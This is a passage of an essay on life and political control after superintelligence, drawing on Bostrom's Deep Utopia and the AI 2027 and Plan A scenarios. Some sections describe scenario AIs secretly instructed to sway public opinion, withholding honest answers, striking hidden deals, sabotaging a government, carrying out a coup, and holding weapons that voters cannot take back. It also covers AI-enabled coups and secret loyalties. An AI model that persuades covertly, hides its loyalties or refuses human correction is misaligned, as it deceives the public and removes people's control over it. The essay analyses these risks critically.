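For shallow redundancy, Bostrom recommends a "leisure culture" that would teach people to live well without a job, through things like hobbies, conversation, the arts and the enjoyment of nature. He considers this problem "relatively superficial" next to deep redundancy, but that seems to underestimate it. The people of Marienthal had a free library and all day to use it, and they read less. Agatonović (2025), replying to the book, points out that work has traditionally been a means of self-realisation, which a new hobby may not replace. Rich societies also haven't had much practice at leisure. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that a century of growth would leave people hardly needing to work. Bostrom reckons that people now work perhaps a quarter less than they did then, and that they took most of the gain as extra consumption, including many positional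 goods. The superconsumers of 2029 would continue this pattern.

### Bostrom's replies to the deep problem

The Independent reports that Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against futility. They don't all answer the same part of the argument, so someone who finds one weak may still accept another.

| What remains | Example | Premise it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Bliss without a drug's side effects | Value: a life can be good without purpose |
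| Rich experience | Delight in a work of art or a scientific truth | Value, for the same reason |
| Activity for its own sake | A walk with the dog, a cup of tea | Effort: doing something can be worthwhile even if it changes nothing |
| Artificial purpose | Climbing Everest on foot | Replacement: the goal includes doing it oneself |
| Ties to culture and other people | A present made by hand for a friend | Replacement: the result counts only if a particular person produces it |

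Bostrom thinks critics dismiss pleasure too easily, and that many would change their minds if they could sample the pleasures that will be available. If he is right, the opium haze isn't obviously a bad outcome. Unlike opium, the haze of 2029 would not ruin people's health or leave their families without support.

In Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, a machine can give anyone a lifetime of whatever experiences they choose, and most people who hear about it say they wouldn't plug in. Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and then to choose between staying in it and leaving for real life. When he told them nothing about the real life, close to half chose to stay. Some of the resistance to Nozick's machine therefore seems to be attachment to the life one already has. But the students were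 imagining a simulated life full of jobs and families, so the result is weak evidence about how people would view a life of pure entertainment.

In a 2024 blog review of *Deep Utopia*, Bayesian Investor argues that Bostrom neglects a stronger reply to the value premise. Some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, so the premise may be a habit of Western academics. The reviewer also expects that anyone who lived for millions of years would change their mind about needing a purpose. Either point would weaken the premise, but neither would help an American with Western values who has lost a career.

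Bostrom's reply to the effort premise draws on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who holds that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value in the world. By that standard, life in a deep utopia lacks meaning. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good. Ordinary judgements give him some support, since few people would call a bedridden grandmother's life meaningless if she delights in her grandchildren, although she can do nothing for them. But she probably helped to raise their parents, and people may admire her partly for that, whereas somebody born in 2035 might never have a history of helping others.

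Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't weigh these goods against each other. Intense pleasure and beauty could plausibly make up for a loss of meaning, but to show that they would, Bostrom needs an account of how much each contributes to a life. He also doesn't defend his theory of meaning against its rivals. So the replies show that the argument from redundancy can fail in several places, but they leave open how good the resulting lives would be.

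### Games, and the limits of playing them

Artificial purpose is the reply that looks most like ordinary life, because people already set themselves goals for fun. Golfers could carry the ball to each hole, but their goal is to get it there themselves with a club, so no machine can do it for them.

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical dialogue whose hero is the idle insect of Aesop's fable, Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A race, for instance, has a goal that can be described without mentioning races, such as crossing a line before other people do. The rules forbid the most efficient way of reaching that goal, which might be to cut across the grass. The runners accept the rules only because they make the race possible.

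Suits imagined a utopia where machines meet every need and argued that nothing would be left to do except play games. His character John Striver is bored and wants to build houses, but the machines can supply any house instantly, so his carpentry is a sport. William Seeker wants to do science, but the computers already hold all the answers, so he can enjoy research only by refusing to look them up, as people do with crosswords. Anyone with a makeshift government job in 2029 is in much the same position as Striver.

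Suits thought such lives could be good, but his book goes on to describe the Grasshopper's vision of people who learn that all their serious work is really a game, and decide that their lives aren't worth living unless they are doing something useful. This is the effort premise again, and pointing to games doesn't answer it, because the golfer needs to hit the ball but it doesn't matter to anybody else whether it goes in.

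Effort can still matter if other people care about the result. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* in Astral Codex Ten discusses one of Bostrom's examples, in which a person promises to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, so that the climb makes somebody happier. Alexander finds this gimmicky but notes a natural version of it, which is playing for a team that one's community cares about. A footballer in the World Cup makes millions of people happy or miserable. But few people can play in a World Cup, and far fewer people care how a village team does.

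He also doubts that sport would survive intact. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody knows exactly how much a given body can lift. If scientists understood genes and training completely, a computer could predict every result, and a contest would only show who had kept to the training programme. Engineered bodies would make this worse, because the best body would win and officials would have to decide which advantages were unfair. He is more hopeful about an idea the book mentions in passing, which is to set aside areas where AIs offer no help or rescue, so that a climber who falls can die, though someone would have to decide whether to save a climber who changes their mind while falling.

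Alexander's doubts about religion are more immediate, because some people turn to it in 2029. Ritual is hard to automate, since no robot can fast on a believer's behalf. But he thinks that if people could find out which religion was true, worship would be about as meaningful as doing one's taxes. A believer in 2029 carries an adviser that may be able to give a well-founded answer on whether God exists. Many believers will presumably not ask it, much as Seeker leaves his answers in the computer.

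### A better carer than the parent

Parenting is the hardest case for Bostrom's view, because many people find most of their purpose in it and the stakes for the child are high. According to Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, another review of the book, he argues that if an AI nanny raises children better than their parents can, and is attentive, stimulating and flawed in all the right ways, then any "D.I.Y. parenting" does a child some harm. Evers and Farisco's *Robotic Childcare* cites research on robots that might help children learn, relieve their stress and even act as their friends, so a weaker version of the problem could arise well before a deep utopia.

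The argument treats parenting as a single task, but it is many tasks. For some, only the result matters. If a robot drives more safely than a father does, he has no good reason to drive his children to school himself, and the same is true if a machine is better at judging whether a rash is serious. Other tasks depend on who does them. A girl who looks for her father in the audience at the school play wants him in particular to be there. For those tasks, the premise that a parent can be replaced is false.

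A parent doesn't harm a child by giving less than the best possible care. People who could afford a professional chef still cook for their children, and nobody accuses them of neglect. The charge of harm becomes serious only when a parent does a task much worse than the best alternative, as with driving. Parents could hand over such tasks and keep the rest. In 2029 they would have more time for the rest than most parents have now, since robots can do the laundry and neither parent has to be at the office.

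A change in what the child wants could spoil this. An AI carer that has been patient every hour since birth may become the one the child looks for in the audience. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for the podcast, mentions a friend who still prefers to talk to him about her problems but would sooner talk to an AI than to some of her other friends. A parent can't prevent such an attachment with rules, because people don't choose whom they're attached to. So the purposes that depend on other people are safe only while those people still want a human in the role.

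### Chess, old video games and unsolved ciphers

Chess players have lived with better machines since 1997 and still enjoy the game, because they want a contest between two people. The main threat to them is an opponent secretly using a computer, so chess sites look for cheats and tournament organisers search players for phones. But Lee Sedol, one of the best go players in history, wanted to be the best at go, not just the best human player. He lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that even if he became number one again, there was an entity that nobody could defeat.

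The hobbyists who rebuilt video games fared worse. A finished game reaches players as machine instructions that people can hardly read. In matching decompilation, volunteers write readable source code that compiles into exactly the same program. Others can then use that code to repair the game, adapt it to new computers or study how its makers solved a problem. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that even a moderately sized game took several active contributors years. The website decomp.dev tracked the percentage completed for each project, and people enjoyed watching the number rise.

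In October 2026 the administrator, who goes by Encounter, announced that the site would close, because "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken". People could now use AI to do much of the work with little effort. They took unfinished projects, had an AI complete them and published the result, contributing almost nothing to the original teams. Encounter wrote that the progress figures had become a "hollow numbers game". McClure (2026) reports in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* that some decompilation groups have given up altogether.

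Encounter, the site's administrator, doesn't blame AI itself. According to the fuller account of the statement in VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Encounter accepts that careful use of AI greatly speeds up the work, and notes that some teams use it while others refuse for legal or ethical reasons. Two of the complaints are about how outsiders behave. They send in contributions they haven't checked, or rush out a barely working version of a game while the volunteers are still decompiling it. They also call the result a decompilation without understanding the code, although many volunteers did the work in order to understand the game.

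As that last complaint shows, the volunteers can still take a game apart by hand to learn how it works, just as people can still learn Italian when an AI already knows it. But the hobby had been partly play and partly useful work, and AI took over the useful work, so the volunteers lost the chance to contribute something other people needed.

People who solve historical ciphers have had a similar loss, though their feelings are more mixed. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report, describes how Carter Church, a 27-year-old engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The AI took six hours to break the letter, which had been sitting unsolved in an online archive. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps a list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.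 He was excited to see old problems solved but uneasy that it had been so easy, and a fellow codebreaker told him, "I feel useless."

Church, by contrast, felt "an unbelievable sense of satisfaction". He had needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking, but he had chosen the letter, spent some evenings on it and had Tomokiyo check the answer. So a person can feel that an achievement is theirs even when an AI did most of it. A superintelligence wouldn't need Church to pick the letter, and it's unclear how much satisfaction he would have felt if he had only asked it what was in the archive.

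Two things explain most of the difference between these cases. The first is whether the activity can be used up. A cipher can be solved for the first time only once, and a game needs decompiling only once, but two friends can play chess again tomorrow. Tomokiyo expects a few ciphers to remain unsolved for years because there is too little related material to help the AI, but the number of ciphers from 1809 is fixed.

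The second is whether the people involved can keep AI out. A chess club can ban computers because both players are in the room and want the same kind of game. Choirs and five-a-side football teams can do the same. The decompilation volunteers published their work openly so that anyone could join in, but this also let anyone finish it without them. They could have worked in private, but then they would have lost many of the newcomers and users who made the work worthwhile. Amateur research, open-source software and encyclopedia writing look more like decompilation, and these are the hobbies that come closest to giving people a useful task.

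### The "very well-funded waiting room"

New Work New Culture makes a related criticism of Plan A. It praises the scenario for combining international checks, public research and a broad dividend, and it agrees that many pointless and dangerous jobs should go. Its point about workshops and places to learn is also about purpose, because neither money nor free time gives people a task. It describes life without one, even on a million dollars a year, as a "very well-funded waiting room".

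Its remedy is "freedom substrates", meaning places, tools and institutions that let people act. Examples include workshops and local production, access to energy and computing that doesn't depend on one supplier, and spaces for care and culture. It also lists five questions for any scenario without compulsory work. Two are directly about purpose. The first is whether there are real places where people can develop judgement and take responsibility. The second is whether new kinds of shared production and care appear or people become "a comfortably supplied audience". The remaining three concern dependence on digital systems, the concentration of tools and the power to contest decisions.

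Defenders of Plan A can make a good case that people would have access to workshops. With the 2035 dividend of $1 million a year each, twenty neighbours could equip a $500,000 workshop for about nine days' income apiece. Robots could build it, and an AI tutor could teach the neighbours to use the tools. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes the AIs of the 2030s as equivalent products that compete for customers, so no single supplier could shut the workshop down. Defenders could add that in a free country the government shouldn't tell people how to spend their days.

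The answer about money is weaker outside the US. For adults who receive $10,000 a year, the same workshop would cost each of the twenty neighbours two and a half years of payments, unless prices had fallen a lot. The answer is also weaker in the slowdown ending, where nobody knows how generous the basic income is and one company's AI does nearly everything.

The decompilation volunteers are a problem for both sides. They were unpaid and had tools, a shared task, free access and a public place to meet, which is nearly everything New Work New Culture recommends. AI broke their community anyway, because they had no way to protect the task. Neither money nor a building can provide that protection, so groups would need to agree on where AI belongs in their work and be able to enforce the agreement. The slower pace of Plan A helps, because people have several years between the first useful AIs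 and the pause in 2035 to find rules that work, much longer than the volunteers had.

### Taking a superintelligence's advice on how to live

Frithjof Bergmann didn't expect people to know what they wanted. In the 1980s he helped set up a centre in Flint, Michigan, where car workers facing layoffs could talk to counsellors and find out what work they "really, really" wanted to do. In the good endings, everyone has an AI counsellor that is far better informed than the ones in Flint.

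Suppose a woman of 45, who used to process insurance claims, asks the AI adviser on her phone what she should do now. Drawing on her messages and data on how thousands of similar people have fared, it suggests restoring wooden boats. She tries it, loves it and is still doing it ten years later. It isn't obvious whether this purpose is her own.

The problem can't be that the idea came from somebody else, since most people owe their purposes to a parent, a teacher or an accident. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who let the world choose their plan of life need no faculty except the "ape-like" one of imitation. The woman did more than imitate, because she tried the boats, noticed that she enjoyed them and kept going when she could have stopped.

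The philosopher John Christman proposed a more exact test. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if they wouldn't have resisted the way it developed, had they been paying attention to it. If the adviser suggested boats because it expected her to love them, she would have no reason to object. If it suggested them because the government wanted fewer people in the big cities, she probably would. The two conversations could be identical, so she can't apply the test without knowing why the adviser suggested boats.

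In the slowdown ending she can't know, because the public AI has had secret instructions before and the adviser doesn't answer honestly on every topic. She could ask it about its reasons, but a system that persuasive could make a bad reason sound acceptable. In Plan A she could check the values its developer has published, which Kokotajlo compares to the ingredients label on food, and ask a rival's AI the same question. That's an advantage of Plan A, as long as the rival's AI doesn't share the first adviser's bias.

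Even weak AI systems can shift people's opinions without their noticing. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had about 1,500 people write a short text on whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant that ran on a 2020 model and favoured one side. The people who used it leaned towards its side in their texts and in a survey afterwards, and most of them didn't notice the slant. Many people have no firm opinion on that topic, and someone who has just lost a career may be equally unsure what to do next.

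Honesty doesn't entirely remove the difficulty. If the adviser can predict that she will take up whichever hobby it mentions first, boats or beekeeping, then it chooses her hobby whatever it says. It could hold back by offering several options with reasons for and against each, or by suggesting that she spend a month on two of them, though it would still be choosing what to list. Its influence shrinks if her reactions are hard to predict, but nobody knows how predictable people are to a superintelligence.

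One system advising nearly everyone could also arrange their lives to fit together. It could steer enough tenors towards a choir in Leeds, or find a boat restorer three neighbours who will come to like boats. This would solve the practical problem of recruiting members, which money doesn't solve. Each member might be delighted, but would have taken up the hobby partly because the others needed another member. Under Christman's test, it matters whether the adviser told them this.

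She could choose not to ask the adviser, as a climber turns down the helicopter, and work out for herself what she wants. That has been one of the longer projects in most people's lives, and it counts as a purpose by Bostrom's definition. But she gives up more than the climber, who wants the climb itself. Someone who spends eight years on the wrong path, when the adviser could have warned them in a minute, may not be glad to have found out alone.

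## Who decides, and what ordinary people can still change

People in the benign endings can ignore the adviser on their phone, but they are still affected by whoever decides what it may tell them. How much say they have in such decisions is a separate question from how well they live.

A landlord treats tenants well by keeping the rent low and the heating on. The landlord consults them by asking what they think of a new roof, but can ignore their answers. Tenants have control only if they can change the rules or replace the landlord, as members of a housing co-operative can. Tenants in all three situations may be equally comfortable for years, until a landlord wants to do something they would hate.

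Political control, in the same sense, is people's ability to change the rules and the rulers that govern them. Three tests help to tell whether they have it:

- *Learning*: can people find out what those in charge are doing?
- *Refusing*: can they decline to go along with it, alone or together?
- *Removing*: can they replace those in charge, even if those in charge would rather stay?

No country passes all three completely, since unelected people run courts, central banks and spy agencies everywhere. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and Congress ended the programme in 2015. So people can still have political control over an unelected body if they can find out what it does and their representatives can overrule it.

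### The Oversight Committee and the public

In the slowdown ending, a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, controls the AIs from November 2027. The whole committee must approve any change to the Spec. Members, their staff and AI assistants can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the strongest models, so no member can secretly ask a superintelligence how to get rid of the others. These rules sensibly protect the members from each other, but nobody else can read the logs or vote.

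A few committee members fantasise about taking over the world but hold back, partly because they fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. In March 2028 the committee discusses whether the Spec could give equal weight to everyone's interests, and whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans, but it mostly puts these questions off.

The public learns very little. At town halls in September 2028, people ask the Vice President who controls the AIs, and he refers vaguely to a group of experts. They don't know that the AI they talk to is instructed to improve their opinion of AI. The White House knows that the peace treaty they are celebrating is a decoy for a bargain between two AIs, but the public doesn't. In 2029 their advisers try to answer honestly "except on certain topics".

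An AI adviser that refuses to explain who gives it orders threatens people's votes, whereas refusing to explain how to make nerve gas does not. In Appendix V, on who rules in the long run, Kokotajlo and colleagues expect that people could normally use cheap AI to investigate who runs their country. They would consider democracy subverted if the committee lied systematically about its power and permanently kept honest superintelligent AI from the public. By this standard, democracy is already failing in 2029 if the forbidden topics include the committee's own power, even with elections on schedule.

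People can still refuse the luxuries and the adviser, and some choose a simpler life. But nobody can opt out of the superintelligent surveillance system, which "mostly limits itself to fighting real crime". For most people that probably means safer streets, but the system could also have other uses that they have no way to discover. Refusing together is harder still. A strike has no force when hardly anyone works, and the organisers of a boycott would have to plan it under surveillance while the AI talked their neighbours out of joining.

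### The 2028 election

Elections continue in the slowdown ending, and in 2028 voters get a choice on who should control the AIs. The Vice President defends the committee, while his opponent wants Congress to have control.

The committee decides how fair the election will be. Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, so in March the members agree to give both major parties the same access to it. Some members act on principle, but the committee also expects that somebody would blow the whistle if it picked the winner, and that Congress, the courts and the public would react badly. Fear of public anger therefore still gives ordinary people some influence over the committee in 2028.

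Equal access for the candidates doesn't make the contest neutral, though. The campaign is about who should control AI, and from May voters can talk to an AI with secret instructions to make them like AI. The Vice President trails badly in March but leads by five points in September. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the recovery to the treaty, a slower arms build-up and more openness from the government. Those could explain the whole shift, but voters couldn't separate their effect from the chatbot's.

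Much weaker chatbots have already shifted voters' views in experiments. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates in the 2024 presidential election. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris version moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, voters on the opposing side moved by around ten points. A change in ratings might not change votes, and in a real campaign people would also hear opposing arguments. But the shifts in the experiments came from a single conversation, and voters in the slowdown ending have six months of conversations.

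### Who rules after 2030

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't think the committee can hold the real power forever without interfering in elections. Sooner or later, people would notice how much power the committee has and demand it back. Its members would then have to give it up or use their AIs to end democracy, perhaps without abolishing elections. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider both outcomes plausible.

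The committee is likely to give up its power if its members are divided. Members who favour democracy could warn the press or Congress. Congress could do little if every AI in the government, industry and the army opposed it, but a divided committee can't use the AIs for one side only. Control could then pass to Congress, where more people would care about outsiders, and eventually to the public.

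If ambitious members purge or buy off the others, the committee keeps its power. Some members may fear that, in a freer society, AI investigators would uncover their past crimes. Superintelligence could also offer a nonviolent takeover plan with almost no risk of failure, in which elections go ahead but the AI steers public opinion towards whatever the committee wants.

Kokotajlo and colleagues think the members would mostly have resolved this conflict in 2028, since Safer-4 could already foresee it. By 2030 each member probably knows whether the committee's hold on power is secure, but outsiders may not. An American who votes in 2032 may have no way to tell whether the vote can still change anything.

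According to Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, three things would help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy: an AI workforce loyal only to its leaders, AIs with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the abilities a coup needs. In the slowdown ending, the AIs obey the committee, which also decides who else may use the strongest models. Humans guard against secret loyalties by reading the AIs' written thoughts, but they lose this protection with Safer-3, whose thoughts only another AI can follow.

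Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that a power grab is avoidable. If developers can make an AI loyal to a person, they can very likely make it loyal to the law instead. They could train military AIs to refuse to help with a coup, or to stay out of a constitutional crisis. The Spec in the story tells AIs not to help with unapproved attempts to change future AIs' goals, but the committee decides what to approve.

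People outside the US, about 24 in every 25 people, have the least control, because countries join a world government under "obvious US control". Even Americans can't change everything, because the new chips run only an AI whose duty to enforce the treaty overrides any later order or retraining. A future Congress that disliked the treaty would first have to replace the chips.

One popular movement does bring down a government, but it succeeds because AI systems turn against the Communist Party. During the protests in China, the AIs sabotage the Party's attempts to suppress them, and drones help carry out the coup. Democratic elections follow, which the protesters may well have wanted.

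### Rival providers and published research in Plan A

Plan A has no Oversight Committee. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo reasons that if AIs run the economy and the armed forces, whoever controls the AIs has nearly all the power, so the first aim is to stop any one group from controlling most of them. He adds that spreading control among several companies in several countries isn't enough, because "a dozen CEOs and three presidents" could still join forces. Companies therefore have to publish how they train their AIs.

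If somebody discovered that Anthropic's AI, Claude, was biased in favour of Anthropic, outsiders could study its training and judge whether the company put the bias there on purpose. Kokotajlo expects many unclear cases, but a president who secretly ordered AIs to be loyal to him in a constitutional crisis would be much easier to catch. Most voters couldn't read the training records themselves, so they would depend on academics, charities and rival companies, as people already do with food safety.

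Reliable lie detectors arrive in the mid-2030s, and voters press politicians to answer questions while connected to one. Kokotajlo admits this could have gone badly. Leaders could use the detectors on their own staff to find likely whistleblowers, while refusing to be tested themselves. He still prefers to allow them, because a government might ignore a ban and build detectors in secret, and then only the powerful would have them. If many independent companies make them, voters can insist on a tester they trust.

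Plan A also makes refusing easier, because someone who distrusts one AI can switch to a competitor's. Kokotajlo proposes replacing mass surveillance with privacy-preserving auditing. A person's data stays on their own devices, and the government sends in a software agent that answers one question, such as whether the owner is a terrorist, and then deletes itself. When Luisa Rodriguez doubts that a would-be dictator would respect the limits, he replies that governments already collect huge amounts of data, and that the tool only restricts what they do with it. That makes it better than present practice, but people still can't refuse the inspection. Their protection depends on who chooses the question, since an agent that can look for terrorists can also look for people planning to join a protest.

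People can't run the most powerful AIs themselves either. Companies publish their methods but withhold the finished models so that terrorists can't strip out the safeguards. It's a reasonable precaution, but it means everyone gets their AI from a supplier that could cut them off.

Rodriguez asks whether all this would stop a president who wanted to be a dictator. "Oh, I don't think it's enough," Kokotajlo says. He hopes the dividend will spread economic power, honest AI advisers will help voters notice when they are losing control, and the US and China will agree not to train AIs to be highly persuasive. He claims only that power would be less concentrated than under the other plans, not that it would be less concentrated than it is now.

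The plan also assumes that governments leave the companies in private hands. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks a government that believed in superintelligence would probably not leave it to private companies, and that voters who dislike the companies would welcome a government takeover. If that happened, a country could end up with a single AI provider that was also its government, and published research would be the main check left.

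In China, the check would be weaker from the start. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A addresses who leads the world in AI but ignores the possibility that AI will concentrate more power in China's party-state. Competition between American companies doesn't help a Chinese citizen whose government blocks those companies' products. Citizens of other countries get access to the AIs and a share of the money, but their governments join the treaty as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", as Alexander puts it in his Astral Codex Ten post.

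### AIs with the last word on force

In 2040, Plan A's governments give aligned AIs the final say over the use of force, including nuclear weapons, while people go on making ordinary policy. Alexander calls these the "sovereignty layer" and the "policy layer". The US President and the Chinese leader still run their countries from day to day, but if somebody attempts a coup or tries to launch the missiles for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses.

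Alexander defends this division by arguing that the remaining dangers by 2040 come from people. A government could break the treaty, cheat on it or start a nuclear war, but all of these require humans to have access to weapons. Once the AIs are reliably safe, leaving the weapons with humans becomes more dangerous than handing them to the AIs.

The division could also protect voters. A president who loses an election can't simply stay in office, partly because soldiers and officials would stop obeying him. If machines replace the soldiers, that protection disappears unless the machines will also refuse unlawful orders. A robot army that obeys the president's every order would be far worse for voters than one with a guardian.

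But nobody can remove the guardian. Even if researchers have aligned it perfectly, people may disagree with it about what the law allows. Suppose that in 2060 most Americans vote to take the weapons back. If the AIs comply, a demagogue who wins one election can undo the protection. If they refuse, voters no longer have the final say over how the state uses force. The AIs could reduce this problem by requiring two votes several years apart, as some constitutions do for amendments, but somebody has to choose that rule before the handover, and the AIs will enforce it afterwards.

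An AI that blocked every coup would be worse for people who live under a dictatorship. In 1974 Portuguese army officers overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted more than four decades, and free elections followed a year later. Such an AI would have saved the regime. Alexander expects each country either to give its AIs its own values or to leave the choice to companies and individuals. A Chinese government that chose the values itself would be unlikely to pick ones that favoured its removal. In the slowdown ending, AIs carry out the coup themselves, but citizens don't decide in either story.

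The handover is also fast. In the scenario, people begin to trust the AIs in 2039 and pass control to them in 2040. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the plan, would prefer a slower handover, according to thezvi, who agrees and says the people who wrote the plan would prefer one too. The scenario gives voters only about a year to settle a question that later voters may be unable to reopen.

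### Why an income may not secure a voice

Both endings provide people with an income, but money and votes may not be enough for an electorate to look after itself. One argument is that rulers have listened to ordinary people in the past because they needed things that people could withhold.

| What rulers needed | What people could do | What replaces it in the endings |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Demand a say in return. Charles I recalled the English Parliament in 1640 because he needed money for a war | Taxes or permit fees on AI and robots |
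| Labour | Strike. A general strike in 1893 won the vote for all Belgian men | AIs and robots |
| Soldiers and police | Refuse to fire. Security forces stood aside when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in 1989 | Robot armies and AI surveillance |
| Officials and experts | Leak, delay or resign, like whoever leaks the memo about Agent-4 in the scenario | AIs in government |

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe an "intelligence curse", named after the resource curse, the poor record of many countries rich in oil or minerals. A state that lives on wage taxes collects more when its people are healthy and educated, so it has a selfish reason to build schools and hospitals. When AI supplies the revenue, a new school adds nothing to it, and citizens become, in Kokotajlo's phrase, "just mouths to feed". Every year the government has to choose between spending on people who can't affect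 its income and spending on data centres, which raise it, or on the army. Even without cruel leaders, each budget can shift a little further away from citizens, and the voters who notice have no leverage from strikes or tax revolts.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose control even if nobody seizes it. Economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they couldn't run without human participation. Companies replace their staff with AIs because competitors have done so, and governments do the same to keep up with their rivals. The companies that grow fastest then lobby for rules that suit them, while AIs write more and more of the news and entertainment that people rely on to judge those rules. Each change makes the next one easier. Aligning each AI with its owner's wishes doesn't prevent this, because every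 owner is under the same pressure. The argument applies more to Plan A than to the slowdown ending, because Plan A has many owners and strong competition.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, describe a similar worry but suggest it may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose work has little market value, including the old, the disabled and the destitute. Rich people also pay taxes even when they have no goodwill, because each expects that if they cheat, a legal system funded by the others' taxes will catch them. In principle, such an arrangement could last.

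It's a good argument, but old people are a special case. They vote, their working children want the state to support them, and workers expect to grow old themselves. The argument is also weaker where people can't vote their rulers out. In China, the basic pension for rural residents averages a little over 200 yuan a month, and retired urban employees receive well over ten times as much. Part of the gap reflects what each group paid in, but rural pensioners haven't been able to contest it in an election. So payments to people who can't work are evidence that votes can replace economic power, as long as the votes still count.

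### Oil states

Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the US in 2029 to "an impoverished country sitting atop giant oil fields". Oil is useful evidence because it gives a government a large income that hardly depends on its citizens' work.

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and region. It found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can tax little and spend generously, which reduces public demand for a say in government. They can also afford larger security forces. And oil makes a country rich without moving people into the kinds of jobs and education that help them organise. All three would apply to an economy that depended on AI for its income.

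Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) disputed the finding. They followed countries over time, some of them back to 1800, and generally didn't find that a country became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the data and found that oil did begin to hold back democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took over oilfields from foreign companies that had kept much of the profit. If they are right, the harm starts when the state collects the money, as it would in both endings.

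The Gulf monarchies come closest to an economy that doesn't need its citizens' labour. In Qatar about one resident in ten is a citizen, and foreigners do nearly all the work outside government. About four in five employed Kuwaiti citizens work for the state, and many of their jobs resemble the makeshift ones of 2029. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits, and his government banned protests.

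Saudi citizens have some influence even so. The government cut state employees' allowances in 2016 and restored them seven months later, after widespread grumbling. But when the oil price collapsed in 2020, the government stopped a monthly cost-of-living payment and tripled the sales tax to 15%, and nobody could vote against it. Kuwait's parliament could question ministers and drive them from office until the emir suspended it in 2024 for up to four years. Kuwaitis kept their free healthcare and state jobs, but lost their main way to object if a later emir takes those away.

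Norway is the obvious counterexample. It has put its oil income into a public fund worth around $2 trillion, and it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. But Norwegians had a constitution from 1814, a government answerable to parliament from 1884 and votes for all men and women by 1913. When oil companies found the first big field in 1969, voters, courts and newspapers could already watch what politicians did with the money. Politicians made the first deposit in the fund about 25 years later.

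Norway also still needs its workers. The fund pays for about a quarter of government spending, and most of the rest comes from taxing people and businesses outside the oil industry. A Norwegian government that neglected its schools would soon be short of money, so we can't learn from Norway whether democracy survives when the state no longer needs anyone's work. Old institutions can also fail. Venezuela had elected governments for four decades before Hugo Chávez took office in 1999. When managers and workers at the state oil company went on strike to force him out in 2002, he dismissed about 18,000 of them, and oil money later paid for the social programmes that helped him win elections.

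Norway's example suggests that public control has to be in place before the money arrives. Plan A roughly follows that order in the US, because the rules on published research come in 2030, two years before the first dividend, when most people still have jobs and can strike. In the slowdown ending, the US is also an old democracy, but the Oversight Committee takes control of the AIs before the wealth arrives, and voters have about a year to respond. In China and other countries without free elections, the evidence from oil suggests that AI wealth would help existing rulers stay in power. Plan A sends many of those countries money and leaves their rulers in place.

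### Who could stop the payments

Alaska has shown how a payment can shrink even in a democracy. In 2016, during a budget crisis, Governor Bill Walker cut the oil dividend from about $2,050 per person to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship on a promise to restore the full payment, but the legislature still sets the amount each year and has mostly paid far less than the old formula would have. Alaskans could punish a politician for the cut but couldn't reverse it. They could also earn a living in the meantime, which Plan A's recipients mostly couldn't.

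Payments abroad are easier to stop, because the recipients can't vote in the country that pays. In 2025 the US government cancelled most of its foreign aid programmes within about two months. In Plan A about 4 billion adults outside the US and China receive money from Washington, and by 2035 many of them may have no other income. A government can also narrow the group it pays. Since 2024 Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had acquired it by marriage, and they have lost their right to many state benefits.

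Trammell and Ho describe an extreme way to give people back some leverage. Each citizen would get a share of the economy's capital and a device that could shut down or even destroy a particular piece of equipment. If enough people used their devices together, the effect would be like a strike. They don't recommend it outright, and they stress the danger of putting destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure. Blackmailers would try to steal the devices, and a government with billions of robots could replace whatever a few million angry citizens switched off.

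Plan A uses the same idea between governments. The US and China can each destroy the other's new data centres, and that threat is a large part of why both keep to the treaty. In the scenario, citizens get no comparable leverage over their own governments.

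## Whether comfort without control is presented as success

People in comfortable dependence are well provided for by a system, such as a government, that they can't direct, refuse or replace. The slowdown ending contains a lot of this dependence, and Plan A contains some. A pleasant daily life doesn't show whether these endings are presented as successes, because people in the race ending live just as pleasantly until the AI kills them.

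### The same year, written twice

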